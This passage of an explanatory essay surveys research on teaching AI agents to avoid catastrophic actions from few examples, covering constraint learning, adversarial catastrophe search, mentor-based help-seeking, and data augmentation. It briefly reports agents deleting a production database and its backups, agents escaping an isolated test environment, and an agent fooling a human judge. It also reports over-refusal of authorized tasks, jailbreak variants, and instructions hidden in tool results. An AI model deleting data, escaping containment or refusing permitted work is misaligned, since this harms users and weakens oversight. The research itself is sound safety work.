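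When Kim and colleagues learned a constraint from a single task, it included walls that were not in the real maze and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them did not work either. But when they looked for one constraint that fit all ten tasks at once, they recovered approximately the whole maze, and the robot matched the experts' reward and safety without having entered the real maze. With this method, an imaginary wall can remain only if none of the experts had a reason to go through it.

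The experiment tested the robot only on the ten tasks it had learned from, so the claim about new tasks rests on a theorem. If the developer draws enough tasks at random from a population, the agent will, on average, be nearly as safe as the experts and earn nearly as much reward on further tasks from that population. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as many tasks. A guarantee about the average is weak for catastrophes, where even one failure is unacceptable, and the theorem does not cover hazards absent from the original population of tasks.

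Recovering the constraint exactly would require much more. Under Kim and colleagues' conditions, the learner needs as many distinct experts as there are combinations of state and action, and the constraint must prevent each one from doing better. Even a 5×5 grid with four possible moves would need 100 experts. Kim and colleagues call exact recovery "a red herring on realistic problems", because an agent needs to know the constraint only where its tasks might take it.

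This is a reason for administrators to demonstrate a variety of tasks to the server agent. The agent should learn more from ten demonstrations that cover upgrades, migrations, clean-ups and restores than from a hundred in which someone deals with a full disk.

### When the agent does not know what the demonstrator wanted

All of this assumes that the agent knows the demonstrator's reward. Without it, a detour is ambiguous. The administrator who compressed her logs may have been protecting the database, or she may simply have wanted the logs compressed. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, which is why these methods generally take the reward as given. (Inverse reward design, the method behind the robot that avoided lava, does not take even a written reward at face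 value.)

An agent could avoid having to infer the rule by staying within the range of behavior it has seen. According to Kim and colleagues, a method by Lindner and others does this without needing a reward. It treats everything outside the demonstrations as unsafe and follows mixtures of the safe demonstrations. Kim and colleagues object that such an agent cannot meaningfully generalize and may do very badly on a new task.

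Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, relaxed the assumption without giving it up. Their method first infers one overall reward that explains everything the expert does. It then splits that reward into two parts,

*r* = *r*(task) + *r*(constraint).

The researchers specify only what the task part may depend on, such as the positions of a tray and its destination. The method makes the task part explain as much of the expert's behavior as it can and treats the rest as the constraint.

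In their main test, Jang and colleagues had a simulated robot carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. The method learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and was then tested in 6,000 environments with three kinds of object. A run counted as a success only if the tray and the object both reached the destination and the object stayed upright. With two objects not in the demonstrations, the method succeeded up to 89.1% of the time and outperformed Anwar and colleagues' method by up to 72%.

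The older method had done reasonably well when the object and route resembled the demonstrations, but its success rate fell sharply with new objects. Jang and colleagues think this is because its constraints still contained parts of the original task. They checked this explanation in a separate set of 100 simulated environments. Their own method's constraints had almost no correlation with the true task reward, while the other methods' constraints correlated highly with it. A real robot arm that had learned from 16 demonstrations with a bar also carried a T-shaped object successfully.

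The split works because someone chose the right features for the task part. That is easy when the task is to move a tray, but harder for an administrator's task, since she may care about speed, cost, tidiness and what her manager will think. If the chosen features leave one of these out, the method will treat an ordinary preference as a safety rule.

### Learning constraints without unsafe data

Most of these methods are also risky to use for catastrophes, because the learner may break the real constraint during training. It works out what the constraint should forbid by repeatedly trying out its current policy, even while its guess is still wrong. Violations are harmless in a simulator but unacceptable on a working server. Some methods learn from stored data instead, but that data has to include behavior that may have been unsafe.

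Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, propose a way to do without both. Their method works in four steps:

1. It learns from safe demonstrations to predict what each action will do.
2. It takes a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration and generates 64 altered versions of the expert's actions.
3. It predicts how each version would turn out, including the likely reward after the 24 steps, and keeps the versions that would earn more than the expert did.
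4. It trains a network to mark those versions as unsafe.

The last step assumes that the expert found the best trajectory the constraint allows, so any better one must break the constraint somewhere. This holds exactly only if the expert is perfect and the predictions are accurate. The method also uses a related fact about the demonstrations themselves, that a small change to the best permitted trajectory can increase the reward only by breaking a constraint.

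In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe regions, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap averaged 0.707 for their method and 0.425 for the leading alternative, although the alternative had also received data that could include violations. They then tested their method on five tasks with simulated walking and running robots, using 50 demonstrations for each. Over 1,000 steps, robots trained with their method's constraints violated the true constraint between 2.8 and 74.3 times on average, depending on the task, compared with 82.3 to 170.1 times for the alternative.

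This is a clear improvement, but 74 violations in 1,000 steps would not be acceptable if each one were a catastrophe. The robots' final training also used 200,000 steps of data from imperfect policies, as the benchmark requires. Zhang and colleagues kept that data out of the constraint learning, and the final training skipped any step that the constraint marked as unsafe. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can find a constraint without unsafe data, but not that it can train a whole agent that way.

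The method depends heavily on knowing the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network's estimate, violations rose to about two to six times their previous level across all five tasks. Training the estimate to match how the true reward changes from point to point reduced violations again, but that requires access to the true reward.

One of their smaller experiments may matter more for developers with very few examples. The researchers gave the learner the form of the constraint, such as "do not go further back than some limit", and left only the number unknown. From a single demonstration, the learner estimated a limit of −2.98 for one robot, when the true value was −3. For another robot with the same limit, it estimated −2.05, which is too strict. So a learner given the right form of rule may need only one example to fill in the details.

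### When the demonstrator had different equipment

A constraint learned from one agent may also be wrong for another. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows, in theory and in experiments, that these methods recover the set of states from which failure has become inevitable, rather than the set in which it has already happened, such as a car lying at the bottom of a cliff. A careful driver avoids both kinds of state, so neither appears in the demonstrations.

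This is partly an advantage, because an agent that knows the point of no return can stop before reaching it. In Kenton and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, agents fell into lava because of jumps they had begun several steps earlier, and such a constraint could prevent that kind of mistake.

The point of no return depends on how well the car can brake, though. A car that travels at 20 meters per second and brakes at 8 meters per second squared needs 25 meters to stop. An agent that learns from the car's driver will stay more than 25 meters from the cliff at that speed. On a wet road, where the brakes are half as effective, the car needs 50 meters. The agent could then be 40 meters from the edge, within its learned constraint, and unable to stop in time.

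The successful transfers to a damaged Ant and to new objects on a tray show that changing the equipment does not always cause problems. They may have worked because those robots can correct themselves quickly, so they reach the point of no return only shortly before the failure itself. Servers differ more in which mistakes can be undone. An administrator with hourly backups on a separate system can safely run commands that would cause permanent data loss without them. A rule learned from such administrators could have permitted the deletion at PocketOS, where the backups were deleted along with the database.

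### From robots to language-model agents

The experiments used grids, mazes, simulated robots and one real robot arm, so they are not direct evidence about language-model agents. Applying the method to an agent with a command line would raise at least three difficulties.

The most basic difficulty is that the calculation compares what the demonstrator did with everything else she could have done, and nobody can list every sequence of shell commands. A language model might be able to propose the relevant ones. Developers could ask it for quicker ways to finish a task that an administrator has completed, then look for the shortcuts that administrators consistently pass over. This would resemble how Zhang and colleagues generate higher-reward alternatives, but the model would have to judge correctly which shortcuts would have worked.

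Another difficulty is choosing the candidate rules. A robot's constraint can refer to its position or speed, while a rule about irreversible harm needs concepts such as backups, ownership and permission. A language model has an advantage here because its training text covers those concepts. If pretraining supplies the right kind of rule, the single demonstration that fixed a robot's limit is a better guide to what is possible than the 100 experts needed to learn an unknown rule in a small grid. This view would then fit well with the view that a pretrained model needs only a few examples, and it also suggests which examples to choose. Some should show a careful person giving up something valuable, and others should show the same person taking an alarming action because it is safe.

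The demonstrations may also be a problem. In Scobee and Sastry's model, a single violation in the demonstrations rules out a constraint completely, which they name as a drawback. A large collection of real administrators' work will include careless deletions that happened to do no harm, and deletions that someone authorized in a conversation the record does not contain. A practical version would have to tolerate some violations, which makes it harder to learn a rule that allows no exceptions.

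Even a correct constraint has no effect until something enforces it. The robot studies enforce the constraint in a separate step, for example by increasing the penalty for as long as the policy violates it, but some of the resulting policies still violated the constraint. A language-model agent could fail at the same step.

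## The view that guarantees require more than examples

On this view, no finite set of examples alone can guarantee that an agent will avoid catastrophes. A guarantee also needs an assumption that links the hazards the agent has seen to those it hasn't, or someone the agent can ask when it meets something new.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter and then finds a vase there. The robot's training doesn't determine whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, and more practice on an empty counter wouldn't either.

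The same argument applies to the server agent. Its three penalized episodes could go exactly the same way in two different worlds, one where a command it has never tried is harmless and necessary for its task, and another where that command is catastrophic. If the agent cannot tell the worlds apart beforehand, it will behave the same way in both, so it will either cause a catastrophe in one or refuse needlessly in the other. An agent that always refuses would be safe in both worlds if doing nothing is safe. The hard part is guaranteeing safety while the agent still does useful work.

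### Searching for catastrophes in advance

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a model in which developers do not have to wait for incidents. The agent works through a series of *episodes*, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a *transcript* of what the agent observed and did. During training, an *oracle*, such as an analyst who reads the transcript, can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic. A transcript counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that it should have coped with them. The agent cannot consult the oracle while it acts, and one catastrophic transcript in the real world counts as failure.

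The oracle can also judge transcripts of events that never happened, so training can begin before the agent acts in the real world. Before each episode, developers search every possible environment for one in which the agent would cause a catastrophe. They add the transcript of that catastrophe to the training data with a reward of −1, then repeat the search until they find no more catastrophes. With a competent learning algorithm, this process ends, and the number of penalized transcripts is at most the time needed to learn the best catastrophe-free policy plus the number of episodes.

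Learning from ordinary experience requires the strong statistical assumption that training covers the situations the agent will meet later. A hazard that arises once in ten million episodes will probably not appear in a million training episodes. An exhaustive search would find it however rarely it arises. Christiano's model therefore needs weaker statistical assumptions, but it relies on a complete search and a reliable oracle. It also assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe, whatever the environment does.

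Nobody can search every environment, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. One substitute is *adversarial training*, in which a second AI system acts as the environment and earns a reward for provoking a catastrophe. The agent's safety then depends on how thorough the adversary is, and Christiano does not expect the method to work on its own. The oracle may also fail, since a capable agent could do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a human judge. He suggests that the judge should be a team of humans and AI systems that together are more competent than the agent.

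It would also be difficult for the adversary to invent situations that the agent cannot distinguish from real ones. Realism was a difficulty in Anthropic's simulations too.

### A rough guess about where the danger lies

A search takes much less work if developers have some idea where to look. *Online Learning 2*, a post describing an idea of Jessica Taylor's, calculates how much less. It treats the problem as a *bandit* problem, in which a learner finds out how good each option is by trying it. Here the options are *K* fixed policies. The learner first explores them under conditions where catastrophes do no damage, either in simulation or by having overseers assess what a policy would do. It then has to choose one policy for real use.

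The payoff of policy *i* in situation *x* is

*M*(*x*, *i*) = *R*(*x*, *i*) − *C*(*x*, *i*)/*τ*,

where *R* is the reward, which is at most *b*, and *C* is the risk of catastrophe. Here *τ* stands for the risk tolerance, a very small number, so even a slight risk costs a great deal. Suppose the learner wants a policy whose average payoff is within *ε* of the best, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. If it only samples situations as they normally arise, a standard algorithm needs a number of trials proportional to

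*K*(*b* + 1/*τ*)² ln(1/*δ*)/*ε*².

The term 1/*τ* makes this number enormous. To avoid it, the learner can use a guess *q̂ᵢ*(*x*) about which situations lead policy *i* to catastrophe. Let *qᵢ*(*x*) be the true distribution of those situations. The guess has a grain of truth if there is a number *a* such that, for every policy and situation,

*a* · *q̂ᵢ*(*x*) ≥ *qᵢ*(*x*).

The learner then samples dangerous situations from its guess, corrects for having sampled them too often, and caps the penalty at *a*(*b* + *ε*). The number of trials becomes proportional to

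*K*(*b* + *a*(*b* + *ε*))² ln(1/*δ*)/*ε*²,

which no longer depends on *τ*. The theorem states that any policy within *ε* of the best under the capped penalty is also within *ε* of the best under the real one. The proof assumes that at least one policy carries no risk, so the best score is at least zero. A policy whose average penalty exceeds *b* + *ε* still scores below −*ε* after capping, so the learner rejects it. The cap makes no difference to the others.

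Suppose that *b* = 1, *ε* = 0.1, *τ* = 10⁻⁶ and *a* = 10. The squared term falls from about 10¹² to 144, so the learner needs about seven billion times fewer trials.

But the condition on the guess is demanding. Suppose that 30% of a policy's catastrophes would be password leaks. If the guess puts that share at 3%, *a* must be at least 10. If it puts the share at zero, no value of *a* is large enough and the theorem does not apply. A guess based only on three deleted databases could easily leave out leaks. *Online Learning 2* acknowledges that a suitable guess may be very difficult to find. It also assumes that the learner knows how often each situation will arise in real use, and it warns that the method fails if the system can escape its simulation during exploration. OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026.

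A sequel removes the separate exploration phase and lets an adversary choose the situations. At each step, the learner either acts or safely checks its choice, which gives no payoff. Over *T* steps, the number of checks and the shortfall in payoff both grow roughly as *T* to the power 5/6, so the average of each per step falls. But the learner still needs rough estimates of how often it should check each choice, and these must never be too low.

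### Asking for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that has no safe exploration phase but can ask a *mentor* for help. The mentor responds by showing what they would do in the current situation, and the agent gets no other feedback.

Let *μₜ* be the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step *t*, given that none has happened yet. Its chance of getting through all *T* steps is the product

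*μ*₁ × *μ*₂ × … × *μ*_*T*.

The usual goal in learning theory is good average performance, which is too weak here. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore define *regret* as the mentor's chance of getting through all *T* steps without catastrophe minus the agent's. They want regret to approach zero as *T* grows, and they want the agent to ask the mentor about a shrinking share of steps.

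To learn anything about situations it has not asked about, the agent needs some link between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Formally, if *π* is the mentor's policy, then for any two situations *x* and *x′*,

|*μₜ*(*x*, *π*(*x*)) − *μₜ*(*x*, *π*(*x′*))| ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x′*‖.

The left side is the difference in safety between following the mentor's advice for *x* and using the advice for *x′* instead. The right side is the distance between the two situations multiplied by a constant *L*.

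Plaut and colleagues prove that even under this assumption, if an agent asks about a shrinking share of steps, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case. The mentor is then certain to avoid catastrophe, while the agent is almost certain to cause one. In their proof, they divide the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice in one section gives no information about the others. There are more sections than questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them.

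Catastrophe can be almost certain even when each wrong guess is nearly harmless. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and *L* = 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But the agent must guess in at least 9,000 sections and will guess wrong on about 450,000 steps, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000. The sections resemble hazard families that have nothing in common, so experience with one doesn't help with another.

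The positive result restricts how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and has a finite *VC dimension*. For a choice between two actions, this is the largest number of situations for which each possible combination of actions is produced by some policy in the class. In the impossible case, the dimension grows without limit because either action can be the safe one in each section. The positive result also requires either that an adversary cannot pick each situation exactly or that the class meets a stricter condition, finite Littlestone dimension.

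Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of questions both approach zero. The agent learns which policies in the class best match the mentor's answers and uses them to propose an action. If the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar enough situation, the agent usually takes it; otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also sometimes asks at random to keep learning.

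Progress can be extremely slow. If describing a situation takes *n* numbers, then over *T* steps the bound on regret shrinks roughly as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), and the bound on questions grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). With *n* = 10 and a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret factor is still 0.52 and the agent may ask roughly 720,000 questions. Reducing the factor to 0.01 would take 10⁴² steps. Nobody could describe a company's servers with ten numbers, so the theorem shows that such learning is possible in principle but gives little indication of how long it would take in practice.

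### Later extensions

In the first model, the agent's only goal was to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that also has to earn reward, in an environment where its actions can have permanent effects, with no reset after a mistake. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Under similar assumptions, the average shortfall per step and the rate at which the agent asks for help both approach zero. An agent that ruined its prospects early would fall far behind the mentor, so an agent that meets this standard must usually avoid such mistakes.

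The guarantee depends on a competent mentor. If the mentor makes catastrophic mistakes, an agent that matches the mentor will not be safe. A company may also run too many agents for people to answer all their questions.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, removed the mentor. Their agent has a policy that works in familiar situations. At each step it either abstains, for a reward of zero, or follows that policy, for a reward of at most 1 or a loss of any size. They measure unfamiliarity as distance from one situation in which the policy is known to work, and assume that the reward changes gradually with distance. Over *T* steps, the agent tries its policy only within a distance of ln *T* (about 14 for a million steps), and stops using it in any region where the results are clearly bad.

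If the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the agent's average shortfall per step approaches zero. But Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if every situation is very unfamiliar. In that case, the agent should always abstain.

This result limits losses, so it offers less protection against a true catastrophe than it may seem to. The agent learns that a region is bad by acting there and taking the loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is strictly irreparable, because the agent can make up for any error given enough time. In practice, a company cannot make up for losing the only copy of its records. The model also requires abstaining to be safe, which it may not be when a disk is about to fill up.

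### Can agents tell when a situation is new?

All of these methods need the agent to recognize unfamiliar situations, and experimental results so far are mixed. Plaut describes an experiment with CoinRun agents that had learned to run to the right-hand wall. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent could hand control to an expert for the rest of the level. Standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, including disagreement within an ensemble, did no better than asking for help at random. Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked when it had no strongly preferred action. In the other, it had a fixed chance of asking at each step, so it was more likely to have asked the longer a level took. Plaut notes that the second method works only because running to the wall does no harm, which leaves the agent time to ask.

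Language models have done somewhat better. Plaut and others gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with tools, and told them to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information. The average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Telling the models only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The experiment did not include a prompt that asked for safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not be what helped. Another language model scored the results.

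### The reply from those who trust pretraining

People who trust pretraining can accept all the impossibility theorems and still expect a few examples to be enough. The theorems describe the worst case, in which someone has arranged the environment so that experience of one danger doesn't help with the next. Real hazards have more in common, such as causing irreversible damage.

The theorems about mentors also assume an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment, which is not true of a language model. Plaut points out that a situation absent from a model's later training may still be familiar from pretraining. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that prior beliefs, updated by Bayes' rule, might replace local generalization.

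Local generalization may also suit pretrained models. It requires only a representation that places similar risks close together, even if the situations look different on the surface. A pretrained network might represent deleting a database as close to leaking a password, although the commands have no words in common. The agent would also need to measure that closeness reliably.

This is a good reason not to expect the worst case, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. Plaut and colleagues note that the Bayesian approach needs prior beliefs that include the truth, or something close to it, and nobody can check this for a language model. In the invented example of the four administrators, three examples still left about 1% of the probability on characters who might destroy data by another route. In experiments by Del Pinal and colleagues, training on one category of harm carried over only partly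 to others.

### What follows for three penalized examples

The theorems show that any learning method of the kind they cover would fail in some environment. The server agent's actual environment may be much easier, so the theorems do not predict that the agent will leak passwords. They do rule out a proof of safety that rests on the three penalties alone. Testing has a similar limit, because passing many tests is evidence of safety only in situations like those tested.

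The positive results do not cover this agent either, because they apply to a learner that can keep asking questions, or keep finding new catastrophes in simulation, for as long as it needs to. This agent gets three penalties and no further help. To use the theorems, a developer would have to add what they require, such as a thorough search for other hazards or a person who can answer the agent's questions.

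The work on mentors also suggests collecting examples of approved actions more than forbidden ones. In the algorithm by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, the agent goes ahead when a mentor has chosen the same action in a similar situation. Under that rule, the PocketOS agent would have had to ask before deleting anything unless someone had approved a similar deletion.

Such an agent would ask many questions at first, and developers may be tempted to train this out of it, as Anthropic did when it penalized Mythos 5 for asking unnecessary questions. The agent would also still have to judge which cases are similar. The command that deletes a spare copy may be nearly identical to the one that deletes the production database, so an agent that judges similarity poorly could treat approval to delete the copy as approval to delete the database.

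## Whether rewording or restaging the examples widens what is learned

A developer with three penalized episodes can write more examples based on them, which is called *data augmentation*. A new example is useful if it contradicts a wrong rule that the agent might otherwise learn, because an agent following that rule will handle the example badly, and training will push it towards a different rule.

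Developers can exclude different rules the agent might have learned by changing a penalized example in different ways. A paraphrase excludes rules that depend on the wording. A functional variant, which causes the same harm by other means or in another setting, excludes rules that depend on one tool, sequence of steps or setting. A benign twin, which is similar but harmless, excludes blanket refusal.

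For the server agent, the developer could start from the incident with the full disk and add six examples.

| Added example | Right action | Rule it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| **Paraphrase:** the alert reads "no space left" instead of "volume at capacity" | Leave the database alone | Avoid the command only when the alert reads "volume at capacity" |
| **Functional variant:** the agent could erase the database's disk through the cloud provider's control interface | Leave the disk alone | Avoid only that command (the command rule) |
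| **Functional variant:** the agent could write a clean-up script that deletes the database overnight | Leave the database out of the script | Avoid only deletions that take effect at once |
| **Functional variant:** the usual command would delete the only copy of some customer records, in a folder named "old-test" | Leave the folder alone | Protect only things with "production" in their name |
| **Benign twin:** the owner asks in writing for the deletion of a spare copy with the usual command, and a tested backup exists | Delete the copy | The command rule and the freeze rule |
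| **Benign twin:** compressing old logs on the production server would free enough space | Compress the logs | Never touch anything with "production" in its name |

Doing the same for the other two incidents gives 18 new examples, or 21 with the originals. These may only partly exclude a rule, because a network can keep a shortcut that usually works. In the set of 21, the usual command would do harm in 9 of the 12 examples that feature it, or 75%, which is between the 70% and 80% thresholds from the *Spurious Tool Use* experiments. The two tasks are too different for those thresholds to apply exactly, but the comparison is a reason to add more twins.

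### How to produce the variants

Several research groups now have language models write scenarios of this kind. A developer could combine their methods into one procedure:

1. Describe how the harm happens without naming the tool. In the three incidents, the agent destroyed data that nobody could restore, and nobody entitled to approve the deletion had done so.
2. Separate the facts that made the action harmful (no backup, no permission) from those that merely accompanied it (the command, the full disk, the word "production").
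3. Vary the tool, the setting and the wording separately, and keep the harmful facts.
4. Run each scenario in an isolated system and check that the action would still do the harm.
5. Write benign twins by changing the harmful facts and keeping the rest.
6. Remove near-duplicates, and check that style and length don't give away the right action.

Step 3 requires a way to tell a rewording from a change of substance. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of needless refusals, gives a language model instructions at three levels. At level 1, the model must keep every entity, event and action and may change only the words. At level 2 it may drop one of them, and at level 3 it may drop any number. A developer could use the same scale to label variants.

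The check in step 4 matters because a rewrite can remove the danger by accident, for example by mentioning a backup. In *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a generator wrote sets of related scenarios, and a verifier checked them and sent back the failures with comments. Human reviewers then examined 2,787 sets, and 97.0% to 99.7% passed, depending on the check.

*Membrane* (2026), which describes a defence for language-model agents, pairs each harmful request with one that uses the same surface mechanism without harmful intent. When a language model generates scenarios, a large share can be near-duplicates or invalid. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), experts wrote seven complete scenarios for each scenario family, and a language model expanded them into 100 candidates for each of 16 kinds of risk. Filters for validity and variety left 67 of each 100. That project produces tests,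 but the same filtering would apply to training data.

### Evidence from text classification

Researchers tried matched pairs on text classifiers before anyone tried them on agents. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to reverse the opinion in movie reviews while changing as little else as possible. A classifier trained on the original reviews relied partly on accidental clues, such as "horror" for bad reviews and "romantic" for good ones. The editors had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data the words appeared in both good and bad reviews and no longer helped predict the opinion.

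The table gives the percentage of reviews that each of two classifiers classified correctly. One is a simple model that counts words, and the other is BERT, an early pretrained language model.

| Training data | Word counts: original reviews | Word counts: edited reviews | BERT: original reviews | BERT: edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
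| 1,700 originals and their edited versions | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

Doubling the number of ordinary reviews in training barely improved the simple model's accuracy on edited reviews, which stayed little better than guessing. Adding the same number of edited reviews instead raised it by 36 points. BERT needed the edits much less, probably because the accidental clues did not hold in the much larger body of text it was pretrained on. Even so, its accuracy on Amazon product reviews, a different kind of text, was 85.1% after training with the edits and 80.0% after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

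Later results were less favorable. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They sorted the human edits by type, such as inserting words or adding a negation, and trained models on one type at a time. A model trained on insertions correctly classified 79.3% of new insertions but only 55.0% of negation edits. A model trained on the same amount of unedited data did better on the negation edits, at 69.3%.

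Joshi and He explain this with a linear model. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1. Each example has features *r*₁ and *r*₂, which determine the label, and *s*, which is merely correlated with it in the training data. For a given label, the features have averages of *yμ*₁, *yμ*₂ and *yμₛ*. Suppose an editor reverses the label by changing only *r*₁. The edited copy has the label −*y*, but its *r*₂ and *s* still have averages of *yμ*₂ and *yμₛ*. Across the originals and copies together, *r*₂ and *s* are uncorrelated with the label, so the model gives both a weight of zero. It correctly ignores *s*, but it also ignores *r*₂, which helps determine the label.

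The model can then do worse than it would have with no edits. If the features all have unit variance and ‖*μ*₁‖² + ‖*μ*₂‖² = ‖*μₛ*‖² = 1, this happens whenever ‖*μ*₁‖² is below about 0.77. To avoid this, the edits have to cover more than about three quarters of the real signal.

Developers could easily teach the agent the wrong cue with benign twins, the harmless versions of hazardous examples. If every twin differs from its original only in the owner's written request, the agent can learn to look for a request and ignore whether a backup exists. It would then carry out a request from an owner who wrongly believes there is a backup. The set also needs pairs in which the owner makes the same request both times and only one case has a backup.

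Even when Joshi and He kept every training set at 1,400 examples, including more types of edit raised accuracy on a different collection of sentences. However, edited examples beat ordinary ones only in sets of fewer than about 2,000. In another comparison, edited data slightly helped BERT (60.2% against 59.7%) but hurt RoBERTa, a model with more pretraining (70.0% against 73.8%). Edits may therefore help developers who have only a few incidents to train on, but they may help less with the agents of 2026, which have had far more pretraining than RoBERTa.

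Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, used a language model to help create altered medical notes. They wanted a classifier that would predict a diagnosis from the notes regardless of which caregiver had written them. The altered notes improved accuracy on unfamiliar data, but the researchers knew beforehand which feature was misleading, as did the designers of the CoinRun test.

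### From one observed attack to a thousand variants

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether seeing one attack is enough to block others like it. The attacks were *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a chat model to help with something it would normally refuse. For each of six attack strategies, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter language model write 1,000 variants of one successful example. They then fine-tuned a classifier to screen incoming prompts. On average across the chat models tested, the classifier reduced the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% and of modified attacks by 93.6%.

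To measure the effect of the variants, Peng and colleagues also trained the classifier on the observed attacks alone, repeated until the dataset was the same size. Across similar and modified attacks, 12% succeeded when the classifier was trained without variants, and about 1.3% succeeded when it was trained with 1,000 variants per strategy. Since the amount of data was equal, the improvement must have come from the variety of the examples.

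Generator size mattered less. Among generators with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, switching from the weakest to the strongest lowered the success rate by about 40%, though some larger generators did worse than smaller ones. Other defences hardly benefited from better generators.

In one of those defences, which works much like the command rule, a language model wrote text patterns and a filter blocked any prompt that matched them. After a single example of each strategy, both the filter and the classifier reduced similar attacks more than fifteenfold, but the filter lost much more of its effectiveness on modified attacks than the classifier did. So the same variants led to a narrower defence when the system could learn only strings of characters.

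These results are encouraging for developers with few examples, but they concern a classifier that blocks prompts, whereas an agent also has to find a safe way to continue its task. The modified attacks were new versions of strategies the classifier had already seen, so the test did not cover a new family of attacks. Peng and colleagues also warn that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single harmful output can do substantial damage.

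### Restaged scenarios for agents

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, generated training scenarios for agents by combining 10 categories of risk, such as financial harm and data privacy, with 6 patterns of failure, such as choosing the wrong tool or believing a false tool response. GPT-5.1 wrote each scenario and a checklist for grading it, using 805 simulated tools. The researchers then trained the agent with reinforcement learning, separately scoring its choice of tools, the inputs it gave them, its final answer and its helpfulness.

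The average failure rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%. The model's score on ordinary tool use fell slightly, from 83.7% to 79.5%. In one example, when a user asked an agent to "clear unnecessary files", most of the comparison models deleted files, while the model trained with the full method asked for confirmation. Supervised fine-tuning on safe transcripts worked less well. It also made Qwen3-8B more vulnerable to instructions hidden in tool results, raising the rate of successful attacks from 5.5% to 21.9%.

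Loye and colleagues could have used the grid to test generalization well by leaving one combination out of training, such as financial harm through the wrong choice of tool, while keeping other financial scenarios and other wrong choices of tool. Leaving out a whole risk category would have been a harder test, closer to a new hazard family. Instead, they tested on existing benchmarks. Two of these had supplied names for the simulated tools, and the grid drew on the risk categories of earlier benchmarks, including two used for testing. They did not reuse the test prompts, but the results don't show whether the agent can handle a combination left out of training.

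The scenarios also included only 118 benign cases out of 2,353. AgentBoundary has a much larger share of them. Each of its sets contains four versions of one workflow, with the same tools: an openly harmful task, a harmful task that looks routine, an ordinary safe task, and an authorized task that looks risky (a "benign twin"). Because the four versions need similar skills, a developer can tell whether an agent failed out of caution or for lack of ability.

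Yang and colleagues used separate sets built on the same principle to train a 14-billion-parameter model that rewrites an agent's reasoning just before the agent acts. They did not change the agent. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of risky-looking authorized tasks that the agent completed, and the second is the percentage of routine-looking harmful tasks that it handled safely.

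| Agent | Alone | With an untrained rewriter | With the trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7 / 99.5 | 46.7 / 87.6 | 57.8 / 99.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6 / 91.2 | 56.4 / 89.7 | 58.9 / 95.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7 / 87.2 | 38.9 / 88.6 | 55.6 / 97.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 38.5 / 83.5 | 41.9 / 83.9 | 50.8 / 94.1 |

Adding a rewriter, even an untrained one, accounted for much of the increase in completed work. But training improved both figures for all four agents, which a general increase or decrease in caution could not have done. Across ten agents, the trained rewriter raised completion of authorized tasks by 18.2 points on average and safe handling of disguised harm by 5.4 points. However, GPT-5.5's safety score across all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%, although it handled disguised harm as safely as before. The training sets also covered a range of risk categories,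 so this too tests new scenarios more than new kinds of hazard.

### Is rewording worth the effort?

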